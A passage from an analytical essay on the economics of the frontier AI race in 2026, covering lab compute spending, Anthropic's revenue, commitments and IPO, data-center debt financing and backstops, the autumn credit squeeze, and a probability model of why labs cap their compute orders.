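Based on the shares Denain and Wu found, developers spend another $3.4 billion to $9.4 billion on other R&D compute for each $1 billion they spend on final training runs. Most of that goes to working out what the final run should be. Many large companies and most governments could afford a final run, so frontier AI would have dozens of competitors if that were the whole cost. Some followers have made good models cheaply by copying what other developers learned, which let them avoid part of the R&D spending.

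Labs also have to pay for research every year, and the cost has been growing. A lab that spends $5 billion to reach the frontier can fall behind later. If rivals that once matched its budget triple theirs, the same $5 billion will buy a third of the research compute that each of them has.

But labs may not need to spend as much as they do. As in the raffle, some of the growth in research budgets may only offset the growth in rivals' budgets. The clearest sign is that Anthropic kept up with OpenAI while paying less than half as much for compute. Google DeepMind also had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, by most estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts DeepMind close behind OpenAI, with the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, and Anthropic well behind OpenAI. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepMind trailed both OpenAI and Anthropic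 at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision.

Anthropic stayed at the frontier in 2025 with $4.1 billion of R&D compute, less than OpenAI had spent the year before. It now spends about six times that. The minimum needed to stay at the frontier has probably risen too, but we can't infer it from the labs' budgets, and cheaper ways of reaching a given level of capability lower it. A fair guess for late 2026 seems to be billions or low tens of billions of dollars a year.

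Renting compute only partly lowers the barrier to entry, because cloud companies want long contracts before they build. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion by early November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. These payments, spread over as long as two decades, are much larger than the R&D bill, since the same capacity will serve customers, and much larger than what the company currently earns. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) says that the company's annual revenue will have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the money. A newcomer therefore has to persuade suppliers and their lenders that it will still be paying years from now.

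A lab can avoid long contracts by renting compute short-term, but this costs more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half its compute bill. Its prospectus says that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under its multi-year contracts. This purchase was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

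Labs also raise the price of compute for one another. Epoch AI reviewed the market in May 2026 and found that rents for AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year. It named Anthropic and OpenAI as the likeliest cause. At $2.60 an hour, the $225 million training run costs $292 million. Unlike in the raffle, where a rival's extra spending didn't affect the ticket price, extra spending on chips raises the price for every lab. If all labs cut their spending together, each remaining dollar would buy somewhat more compute.

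### Customers and researchers on the same chips

Customers' payments help cover the cost of a lab's chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 rose fourteenfold from a year before, while its spending on serving customers rose 135 percent to $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The table treats all of this spending as compute.

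| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Compute for customers | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Revenue left after serving customers | about $0.1 billion | $13.9 billion |
| All other compute, mostly research | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion |

In early 2025, the company's revenue from customers, minus the cost of serving them, covered only about a tenth of its other compute, so investors had to pay for nearly all the research. A year later, it was twice the cost of the other compute. Salaries and other expenses more than used up the rest, leaving a small operating loss for the half year, but customers could now pay for most of the company's research chips.

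Using chips to serve customers can therefore increase the compute a lab has for research. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in almost seven dollars on average. A lab with that return can use some of its chips to serve customers and spend the proceeds on renting several times as many for research.

A lab can serve more customers without taking chips from research only if there are more chips to rent. A lab with 100,000 chips might use 30,000 to serve customers and 70,000 for research. Suppose a popular new product creates enough demand to fill another 10,000. If the lab can rent those 10,000, its researchers lose no chips, and revenue from the new customers will soon increase their budget. If every data center is full for the next six months, the lab must either turn customers away or take one in seven of the researchers' chips.

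Compute was in short supply for much of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year, and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In May Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalent chips, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2. At $2 an hour each, 300,000 chips would cost about $5.3 billion a year. The rest pays for the share of Colossus 2 and, Epoch AI suspects, a large premium.

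The chips belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and is also trying to build frontier models. It rented a rival chips that it could have used for its own research, though it also planned to expand Colossus 2. Google and Meta make similar choices internally. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's own models for companies. Meta needs many of its chips to choose the posts and ads that people see. By outside estimates, this took about half of its compute in mid-2025, before it shifted its priorities toward frontier AI.

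Customers' willingness to pay can also change faster than a lab's costs. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from about $2.06 to about $1.70 in that period, mostly because of the expensive short-term rentals. The seven dollars earned per dollar spent on serving customers is also an average, so the next chip a lab assigns to customers may earn much less, particularly if the keenest buyers already have what they need.

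Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell AI products that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To rely on them less, it has begun leasing its own capacity. These leases are also long commitments, while many of its customers can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. If demand dropped, Anthropic would have more chips free for research but less money to pay for them.

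## How labs raise the money, and when lenders hold back

A lab can rent chips instead of buying them, but someone still has to buy them before they can run. Much of the money comes from banks, insurers and private-credit funds, which pool investors' savings and lend them directly to companies.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of one such project. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. At the time, its annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt for the project. Lenders had agreed to much of it early that year, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

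### From an investor to a running chip

Suppose an insurance company lends a dollar to AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which is a company that exists only for this deal. The SPV buys racks of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments are used to repay the insurer with interest. The racks are collateral, so if the payments stop, the lenders can have them sold to recover some of their money.

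A lender to the SPV has to assess only one lease and one set of machines, rather than everything else Anthropic might do with its money. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo committed $34.5 billion on these terms, enough for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. The SPV draws the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the hardware delivered.

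Separate loans pay for the powered buildings that house the racks. Five project companies, each with its own site, borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They lease the buildings to Fluidstack, a neocloud, which supplies the space to Anthropic. At the Lake Mariner site, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease and starts paying rent as each building is ready. The site's developer, TeraWulf, has promised to fund the buildings to completion.

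The insurer's money therefore pays for running chips without passing through Anthropic's bank account. Anthropic contributes a promise to pay. Repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly installments at 6 percent interest, for example, would take about $8.2 billion a year, nearly all the revenue Anthropic was earning when it announced the project. The lenders were relying on Anthropic's revenue to grow, and some wanted protection in case it didn't.

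### Who loses if the payments stop

The SPV's debt is split into three tranches with different claims on the lease payments and the racks. Broadcom, which profits when more TPU systems go into use, backstops two of them, meaning it promises to cover part of the lenders' losses.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
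| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the SPV still owed the full $34.5 billion and the racks sold for $20 billion, all of that would go to the A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion. Broadcom would pay them the other $10 billion, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would be repaid in full, the B lenders would get the remaining $2 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. Broadcom's reported maximum exposure is $29 billion, so it would reach its limit only if the racks were almost worthless.

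Broadcom has a longer record and more varied income than Anthropic, so lenders find its promise easier to trust. The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on what the backstop is worth to the A2 lenders, because they also get their money back first.

But the gap doesn't show what the whole deal would have cost without Broadcom. Investors took Anthropic's risk without a backstop on only 13 percent of the debt. Raising another $30 billion without a backstop might have required a much higher rate or been impossible.

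Google plays a similar role for the buildings. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's protection starts only when the lease does, so it doesn't help lenders if a building is finished late. That may be one reason the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent, two percentage points more than A2.

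Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be what limits frontier compute in the near term. Lenders had already provided nearly $50 billion for a fairly small company, and the labs had since grown. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February 2026, and Anthropic's had passed $47 billion by May. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone described the chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If the early loans performed well, more investors would presumably join.

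The case is good evidence that a lab's current revenue does not cap what it can finance. It is weaker evidence about the limits of lending, because a study of completed deals leaves out the loans that investors refused. The conclusion also assumes that suppliers will keep sharing the risk. If 20 gigawatts cost about as much per gigawatt as the first deal, and Broadcom backed the same share of the debt, its guarantees would total roughly $600 billion. That total would shrink as the labs made their payments, but few companies could credibly guarantee so much.

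### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Lending fell sharply soon afterward. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* (Mills, 2026). Monthly totals can mislead, though, because individual deals are so large that the $34.5 billion chip financing alone exceeded everything issued in September.

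Other signs pointed the same way, though. Yields on the debt of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, rose above 15 percent. A bond's yield is the return a buyer would earn at its current price, so it rises when the price falls. A bond that will pay $109 in a year yields 9 percent if it sells for $100, and about 15 percent if nervous owners sell it for $95. CoreWeave would have to offer new lenders a similar return.

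Mills also reports that about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data center campus had become stressed, and that Firmus, another neocloud, had shelved a share sale. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was approaching the limit of what it could lend to the sector, according to Ma.

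A bank that reaches such a limit stops lending even to borrowers who would pay more. The limit matters because higher interest alone would not make chips unaffordable. A neocloud that borrows $10 billion and repays it in five equal yearly installments pays about $2.5 billion a year at 8.5 percent and $3.0 billion at 15 percent. That is 18 percent more, while chip rents had risen about 30 percent by May. Some customers would probably have covered the difference. But if nobody will lend a neocloud the money for a data center, it can't build one, even if customers offer higher rent.

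Apart from their own limits, lenders had reasons to worry about repayment. The research firm Gartner forecast that AI providers would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, attributed the fall in neocloud shares partly to rising interest rates and partly to slower growth in AI sales. Anthropic's revenue had grown by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by less in the third. Neoclouds had borrowed assuming that demand would keep growing very fast.

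Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. His company SpaceX competes with neoclouds to rent out compute, so it would gain if customers believed him. Still, the larger deals fit his claim fairly well. By early November, SpaceX had closed $40 billion in debt financing and Microsoft had raised $25 billion. Ma reports that Bank of America analysts told clients plenty of capital was still available for companies with strong credit ratings and for projects with supplier backstops.

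Hyperscalers can also pay for construction with cash from their older businesses, and a handful of them expected to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. But even some of the strongest were under financial pressure. The rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook for Meta's credit to negative, citing negative cash flow and uncertainty about its spending plans. Meta planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and a committee of its directors thought it prudent to sell before other companies took up the available capital. Governments could lend for strategic reasons where banks would not, but public money on this scale would need political support as well as a belief in AGI.

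### A lab with cash and suppliers without it

Anthropic had no trouble raising money that autumn. On November 18, its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, raised a record $81.3 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). The price of $83 per share was above the company's proposed range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

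Anthropic had already raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. Rijo, citing the amended prospectus, reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier.

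This compares with the commitments of about $895 billion. Of that total, Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Of all its commitments, $69.8 billion was due within a year of September 30. Before the share sale, the company had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about twice the amount due that year. The sale added to its cash, though perhaps not by the full $81.3 billion, because the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, provides for existing shareholders to sell too.

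The later years look harder to fund. An amendment of November 10 raised Anthropic's total compute commitments to $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). After the first year, the commitments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, and its cash can cover the gap only for a while.

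Some of this compute may never arrive, because the suppliers have to finance it first. According to filing passages quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions that have not yet been met or carry termination rights that can already be used. The conditions include a supplier's ability to find financing, buildings or regulatory approval, so the amount that depends on financing alone is smaller. Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due in the first year, so a failure to finance these projects would mostly reduce the compute Anthropic receives after September 2027.

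The British neocloud Nscale shows how this can happen. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years to rent capacity at Nscale's campus in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reported that by October 20 the companies were discussing a second deal of the same size. Yet at the end of October, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for the data center, and Anthropic could walk away if the funding missed a deadline, according to *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026).

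Nick Patience (2026) wrote in his newsletter *Patience on AI* that, as of November 19, Nscale still had not found the financing on which up to $44.6 billion of the contract depended. That week, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had said the company's support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective." Nvidia's commitments would apply only once a neocloud had its own financing and capacity in operation, so they would do little to help a company still looking for its first loan.

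Anthropic's contract with the neocloud Lambda is also in doubt. It is worth about $35 billion and covers a site in Nueces County, Texas, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Anthropic may end the contract because Lambda missed a deadline for securing its lease, though the delay may have nothing to do with a shortage of money.

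If such projects fail, Anthropic will depend for longer on the compute it rents from SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that either company can end that arrangement with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the rental now covers two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A lab with more than $100 billion can thus run short of compute because its suppliers lack credit. It could lend them the money, but then it would take on the risk that other lenders refused.

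### How to tell which input binds

To test whether money is limiting a lab, one would ideally give it an extra billion dollars and count its working chips six months later. If the number had not changed, money was not what limited the lab. Outsiders can't run this test, so they have to look at prices, idle capacity, canceled orders and whether customers can get what they want to buy.

| What is scarce | Rent for working chips | What stands idle | Why orders fall through | Customers |
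|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rises | Buildings with power | Chipmakers can't deliver | Rationed |
| Power or buildings | Rises | Chips in storage | Sites are late | Rationed |
| Money | Rises if demand holds up | Sites that developers can't afford to fill | Buyers or suppliers can't borrow | Rationed |
| Customers | Falls | Working chips | Buyers no longer want the capacity | Served quickly, often at a discount |

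High rents and rationed customers show that compute is scarce, but not why. A credit squeeze can even raise rents, because it stops new data centers from competing with existing ones. Borrowing costs help identify the cause, but they are ambiguous because lenders also pull back when they expect demand to fall. The best evidence is an order that failed for a known reason while the customer still wanted the compute.

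In early 2026, compute appeared to be scarce and money fairly easy to get. Chip rents were rising, and Anthropic agreed to pay a high price for SpaceX's chips. Lenders were financing data centers based on future rent, and AI debt issuance reached $113 billion in June. An extra billion dollars would have helped a lab outbid another for existing chips but added few new ones in the short run.

It is harder to say whether chips or power was scarcer. Epoch AI notes that a site with a large power connection and permits is very different from an empty piece of land, and that Anthropic and Fluidstack used several developers to build in parallel. This suggests that a lack of suitable sites seriously limited new construction. It doesn't rule out a chip shortage too, since a project can be short of both.

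By late 2026, Anthropic had plenty of cash but was still short of compute. It relied on expensive short-term rentals, and its customers kept running into limits. A November survey by the research firm Futurum found that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62 percent of companies using Claude, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini, Patience reports. Plan allowances can also help sell more expensive plans, so not all of this reflects a shortage, but the gap between Claude and its rivals suggests that Anthropic was unusually short of compute.

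Many neoclouds were limited mainly by how much money they could raise. Nscale couldn't finance its first contract with a customer that already wanted to buy more, which supports Huang's claim that capital is scarce for neoclouds. But capital may be scarce partly because lenders doubt that demand will last for the full term of a loan.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing commitments of about $11 billion, according to press reports that Ma cites. In 2025, it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so it has relied heavily on outside money. A disappointing round tightens its budget but doesn't prove that it bought less compute, and it might have raised more by accepting a lower price for its shares. A canceled chip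 order or a postponed training run would be stronger evidence of a cut in compute.

The autumn squeeze therefore only partly contradicts Epoch AI's conclusion. Anthropic could still finance its growth, and lenders still liked projects with a strong backstop. But the August study followed projects whose suppliers had found financing, and by November financing was constraining some of the suppliers Anthropic was counting on next.

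### Whose belief pays for the race

An obvious objection to treating the motive to race and the means to race as separate is that both depend on belief in AGI. Investors will fund the labs while they believe in it and withdraw their money if they stop, so the labs' budgets would rise and fall with belief.

This is largely right for shareholders. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic gave up about 5.4 percent of the company to raise $81.3 billion. If investors had thought it was worth half as much, it would have had to give up 10.8 percent to raise the same money. Anthropic was offering these investors a version of the labs' own belief. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic presents AI that improves itself as its core business plan and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals.

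The valuation was high, at about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but an investor who merely expected several more years of rapid growth might have paid it. We therefore can't tell from the share price whether the buyers believed in AGI or in a very successful software company.

Lenders have much less to gain from AGI than shareholders do. Suppose a lab has a 10 percent chance of building AGI first, and will be worth $30 trillion if it does and nothing if it doesn't. A shareholder who pays $15 billion for 1 percent of the lab gets $300 billion one time in ten, or $30 billion on average. A lender who provides the same $15 billion for a year at 8.5 percent gets back $16.3 billion one time in ten, or $1.6 billion on average, plus whatever the collateral is worth. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the shareholder's average return rises by $30 billion and the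 lender's by $1.6 billion.

A lender who believes in AGI might still lend more readily, because a lab that is about to build it seems more likely to pay its bills. But the lender needs to be paid every year, including the years before AGI, and customer contracts are better evidence of that than the prospect of a large payoff. In June, Kahn reports, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, far less than the $69.8 billion it would soon owe in a single year.

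Suppliers such as Broadcom and Google sell more if the buildout continues, so they have a reason to guarantee loans that cautious investors would otherwise refuse. With a guarantee, an insurer can help finance the race without believing that winning it will pay off. The arrangement is weakest when AI sales fall, because the suppliers would then earn less from AI just as lenders called on their guarantees. Google is in less danger than a company that depends mainly on selling AI chips, because it also earns money from advertising.

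The lab's own belief cannot guarantee any of this money. Anthropic was discussing a second contract with Nscale, so Nscale's difficulties did not come from a loss of faith at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are both pursuing AGI, yet in the same autumn one raised a record sum and the other had to lower its target. Investors who expect somebody to build AGI still have to decide which company to back and how large a stake they want in return.

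## Why labs that expect AGI soon still limit what they buy

Labs choose some of the limits on their own spending. Data centers take a year or two to build, so a lab has to order compute long before it knows how much its customers will pay. If it orders too much, the bills can bankrupt it and take it out of the race.

### Amodei's trillion-dollar order

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute. Amodei had just guessed that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" in a data center was one to three years away. Patel argued that such AI would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expected it should want the biggest data center they could get.

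Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but less sure about when the revenue would follow. Even if AI can invent new drugs, companies still have to test and manufacture them, and regulators have to approve them. He thought the trillions in revenue might take one or two years to arrive, and he didn't entirely rule out five.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To be ready for that growth, Anthropic would have to order compute in advance at $1 trillion a year, or $5 trillion over five years. Amodei named several ways this could go wrong, and his growth rates imply the following gaps.

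| Revenue growth | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Gap to a $1 trillion compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Slightly less than tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Even the smallest gap is larger than the $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit that Anthropic had before its IPO. Amodei said no hedge on earth could save the company in that case. He preferred to buy enough compute for strong growth but not for another tenfold increase every year, even if Anthropic might have to turn some customers away.

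Patel objected that a lab with a country of geniuses wouldn't need to wait for customers, because it could put the geniuses to work on AI research. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Suppliers could not have filled the trillion-dollar order anyway. Amodei estimated that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and 30 to 40 in 2027, and that each gigawatt would cost $10 billion to $15 billion per year. A trillion dollars a year would pay for at least 67 gigawatts, more than he expected the industry to build in both years combined. His caution therefore matters only for orders small enough for suppliers to fill.

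Patel also suggested that Amodei was acting as if trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. His argument for limiting purchases doesn't require much doubt about AGI, because an error of one year can bankrupt a lab. A lab could be right that AGI will arrive in 2029 and still be unable to pay a bill due in 2028.

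### The cone of uncertainty

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in a May 2026 podcast interview that if the company buys too much compute, it goes out of business, and if it buys too little, it can't serve its customers and falls behind the frontier (Invest Like the Best, *Krishna Rao*, 2026; transcript in Sozai, *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*).

Rao calls the range of possible outcomes a "cone of uncertainty" because it widens the further ahead one looks. After two years, revenue that grows 10 percent a month is about 10 times as large, and at 15 percent a month it is about 29 times as large. A lab that plans for the higher rate and gets the lower one has ordered roughly three times as much compute as it needs.

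Anthropic considers several scenarios for the next one to two years and estimates how much compute it would need in each to stay at the frontier, serve customers and supply its own staff. Rao says the company aims toward the top of the range.

The company's growth in 2026 shows how quickly the forecast can change. Revenue rose by about 140 percent between the first and second quarters, enough to multiply it by about 35 over a year if that rate continued. Between the second and third quarters it rose by 47 percent, which would multiply it by less than five. That is close to the slower growth in Amodei's example. A company that had placed its orders in the spring expecting the faster rate to last would have been in serious trouble.

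Buying too little has also hurt Anthropic. By April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. When the company capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, Axios reported. The shortage led Anthropic to rent expensive short-term compute, but it stayed at the frontier, and a company can recover from a shortage more easily than from bankruptcy.

### A bet that can end the race

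A made-up example shows why a lab might limit its purchases even when the prize is huge. Suppose a lab with no rich parent company has a 30 percent chance of building AGI first. Ordering more compute would raise this to 40 percent if demand arrives in time to pay for it. The lab thinks that is 70 percent likely. If demand doesn't arrive, the lab goes bankrupt and has no chance. Placing the order would therefore lower its chance of winning to 0.7 × 40 = 28 percent, so it shouldn't order.

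More generally, call the existing chance w, the increase Δ and the probability that demand arrives p. The lab should order only if p(w + Δ) is greater than w, which is the same as

pΔ > (1 − p)w.

The left side is the lab's expected gain, here 0.07, and the right side is its expected loss, here 0.09.

A large enough prize can justify almost any price in dollars, but it can't justify the order in this example, because the order lowers the lab's chance of winning that prize from 30% to 28%. If winning is worth $1 trillion, the lab expects $300 billion without the order and $280 billion with it. If winning is worth $10 trillion, it expects $3 trillion without the order and $2.8 trillion with it.

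With the other numbers unchanged, the lab should order if it thinks demand is more than 75 percent likely to arrive. Expecting AGI soon makes the order more attractive if the lab also expects AGI to bring in revenue before the bills come due. A lab that was certain of winning before its first large bill could ignore the risk of bankruptcy, but Amodei's guess of one to three years is far too imprecise for that certainty.

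A lab that is further behind has less to lose. If it has a 10 percent chance of winning, the same 10-point gain is worth the risk once demand is more than 50 percent likely. For a leader with a 50 percent chance, demand would need to be more than 83 percent likely.

### Leaders who say they would rather overspend

Mark Zuckerberg made his remark about misspending a couple hundred billion dollars in September 2025, soon after Meta pledged to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. The pledge covers all of Meta's planned US investment, including ordinary business operations (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). Zuckerberg accepted that AI might be a bubble and cited railroads and the dot-com boom as precedents (Particle.news, *Zuckerberg Says AI Bubble Is Possible, Defends Massive Spend to Win Superintelligence*). In a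 July post about spending hundreds of billions on compute, he had written, "We have the capital from our business to do this" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

Meta's spending has been consistent with these statements. After the September interview, the company expected capital expenditures of $70 billion to $72 billion for 2025, Newsday reported. With its second-quarter results for 2026, Meta (2026) forecast $130 billion to $145 billion for the year. Its third-quarter operating income was 37 percent lower than a year earlier but still $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Both AI and legal settlements reduced profit, as Gerut (2026) points out in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

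A stronger statement attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page is secondhand. In a16z's *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, a conversation apparently from autumn 2025, the investor Gavin Baker says Page "apparently said internally" that he would happily go bankrupt rather than lose the race. Baker doesn't say when Page said this. He thinks Google, and perhaps Meta, see winning as a matter of survival.

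Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, or 121 percent of the cash its operations brought in. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter, and needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth to meet its plan for the year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. But Alphabet also earned $26.2 billion that quarter, so it isn't close to bankruptcy, and much of its compute serves cloud customers. The spending is therefore weak evidence that anyone there would risk the company to win AGI.

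A parent company's profits change the calculation in the example. If demand doesn't arrive, Meta loses money but its lab stays in the race. Suppose that it would lose $200 billion in that case and break even on the order otherwise. With the same probabilities as before, the order is worthwhile if

0.7 × 0.1 × V > 0.3 × $200 billion,

or if the prize V is worth more than about $857 billion. The size of the prize now matters, as it did in the raffle. A winner-take-all belief can therefore justify overspending at Meta or Google more easily than at Anthropic, even if all three believe it equally strongly.

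OpenAI is an exception. It has no parent to absorb its losses, yet Baker's interviewer estimated that it had committed to more than $1 trillion of deals by the time they spoke. OpenAI may have been more confident about demand than Amodei was. It may also have expected to renegotiate if demand fell short, or thought it would survive bankruptcy.

### When bankruptcy isn't the end, or waiting is

The example assumes that a bankrupt lab has no chance of winning. In practice, creditors might keep it running, or a richer company might buy it for its models and researchers. In the original example, the order becomes worthwhile if the lab would still have more than about a 7 percent chance of winning after running out of money. A lab might therefore take the risk even if it expects a rescue to leave it with a fairly small chance of winning.

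A lab's researchers, shareholders and founders may value a rescue differently. If Microsoft bought a failed lab and kept its research team together, the researchers might still build AGI first. But the lab's shareholders could lose everything, and its founders might lose control of how their successors used AGI. A founder who wants to win and one who mainly wants to influence what the winner does could therefore make different decisions even if they shared the same forecast.

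The lab's chance may also fall if it doesn't order. Suppose rivals are buying heavily and the lab's chance will drop to 20 percent if it holds back. Ordering still gives it a 28 percent chance, so in this case it should take the risk. Patel makes this point about a competitor with a trillion dollars of compute. Holding back doesn't protect the lab if falling behind is as final as going bankrupt.

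Amodei replied that the rivals might go bankrupt. If demand doesn't arrive and some of them go bankrupt, a cautious lab's chance of winning might rise from 20 to 50 percent. Holding back would then give it a 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 percent chance, slightly better than ordering. But this works only if the main rivals can go bankrupt, and Google and Meta probably won't.

### Moving research chips to customers

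A lab that has ordered too much compute can try to earn more from it. Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips for research, internal work and customers, and Rao says it can shift them between these uses at fairly short notice. He says that if Anthropic's employees stopped using its models, the freed compute could serve customers and bring in billions of dollars of revenue.

Amodei gave Patel a simplified model of how this affects profit. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. The lab has already bought the chips, so demand determines how many are left for research. The table extends his example to weaker and stronger demand and ignores salaries and other costs.

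| Revenue from customers | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

Whether the lab in the top row can break even depends on why it serves so few customers. Suppose it has been turning customers away to keep compute for research, and investors have been covering its $10 billion loss. If the investors stop, the lab can break even by moving $3.3 billion of compute from research to the waiting customers, which is less than 5 percent of the compute research uses.

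If no customers are waiting for more compute, the lab has to attract new ones, perhaps by cutting prices. A 20 percent cut would also reduce what existing customers pay, so the lab would have to move $11.7 billion of compute, a sixth of its research total, and sell all of it. If demand is too weak even at lower prices, moving compute doesn't help. This option therefore works best when investors lose patience while customers still want more, and worst when demand is weak, which is the case Amodei was worried about.

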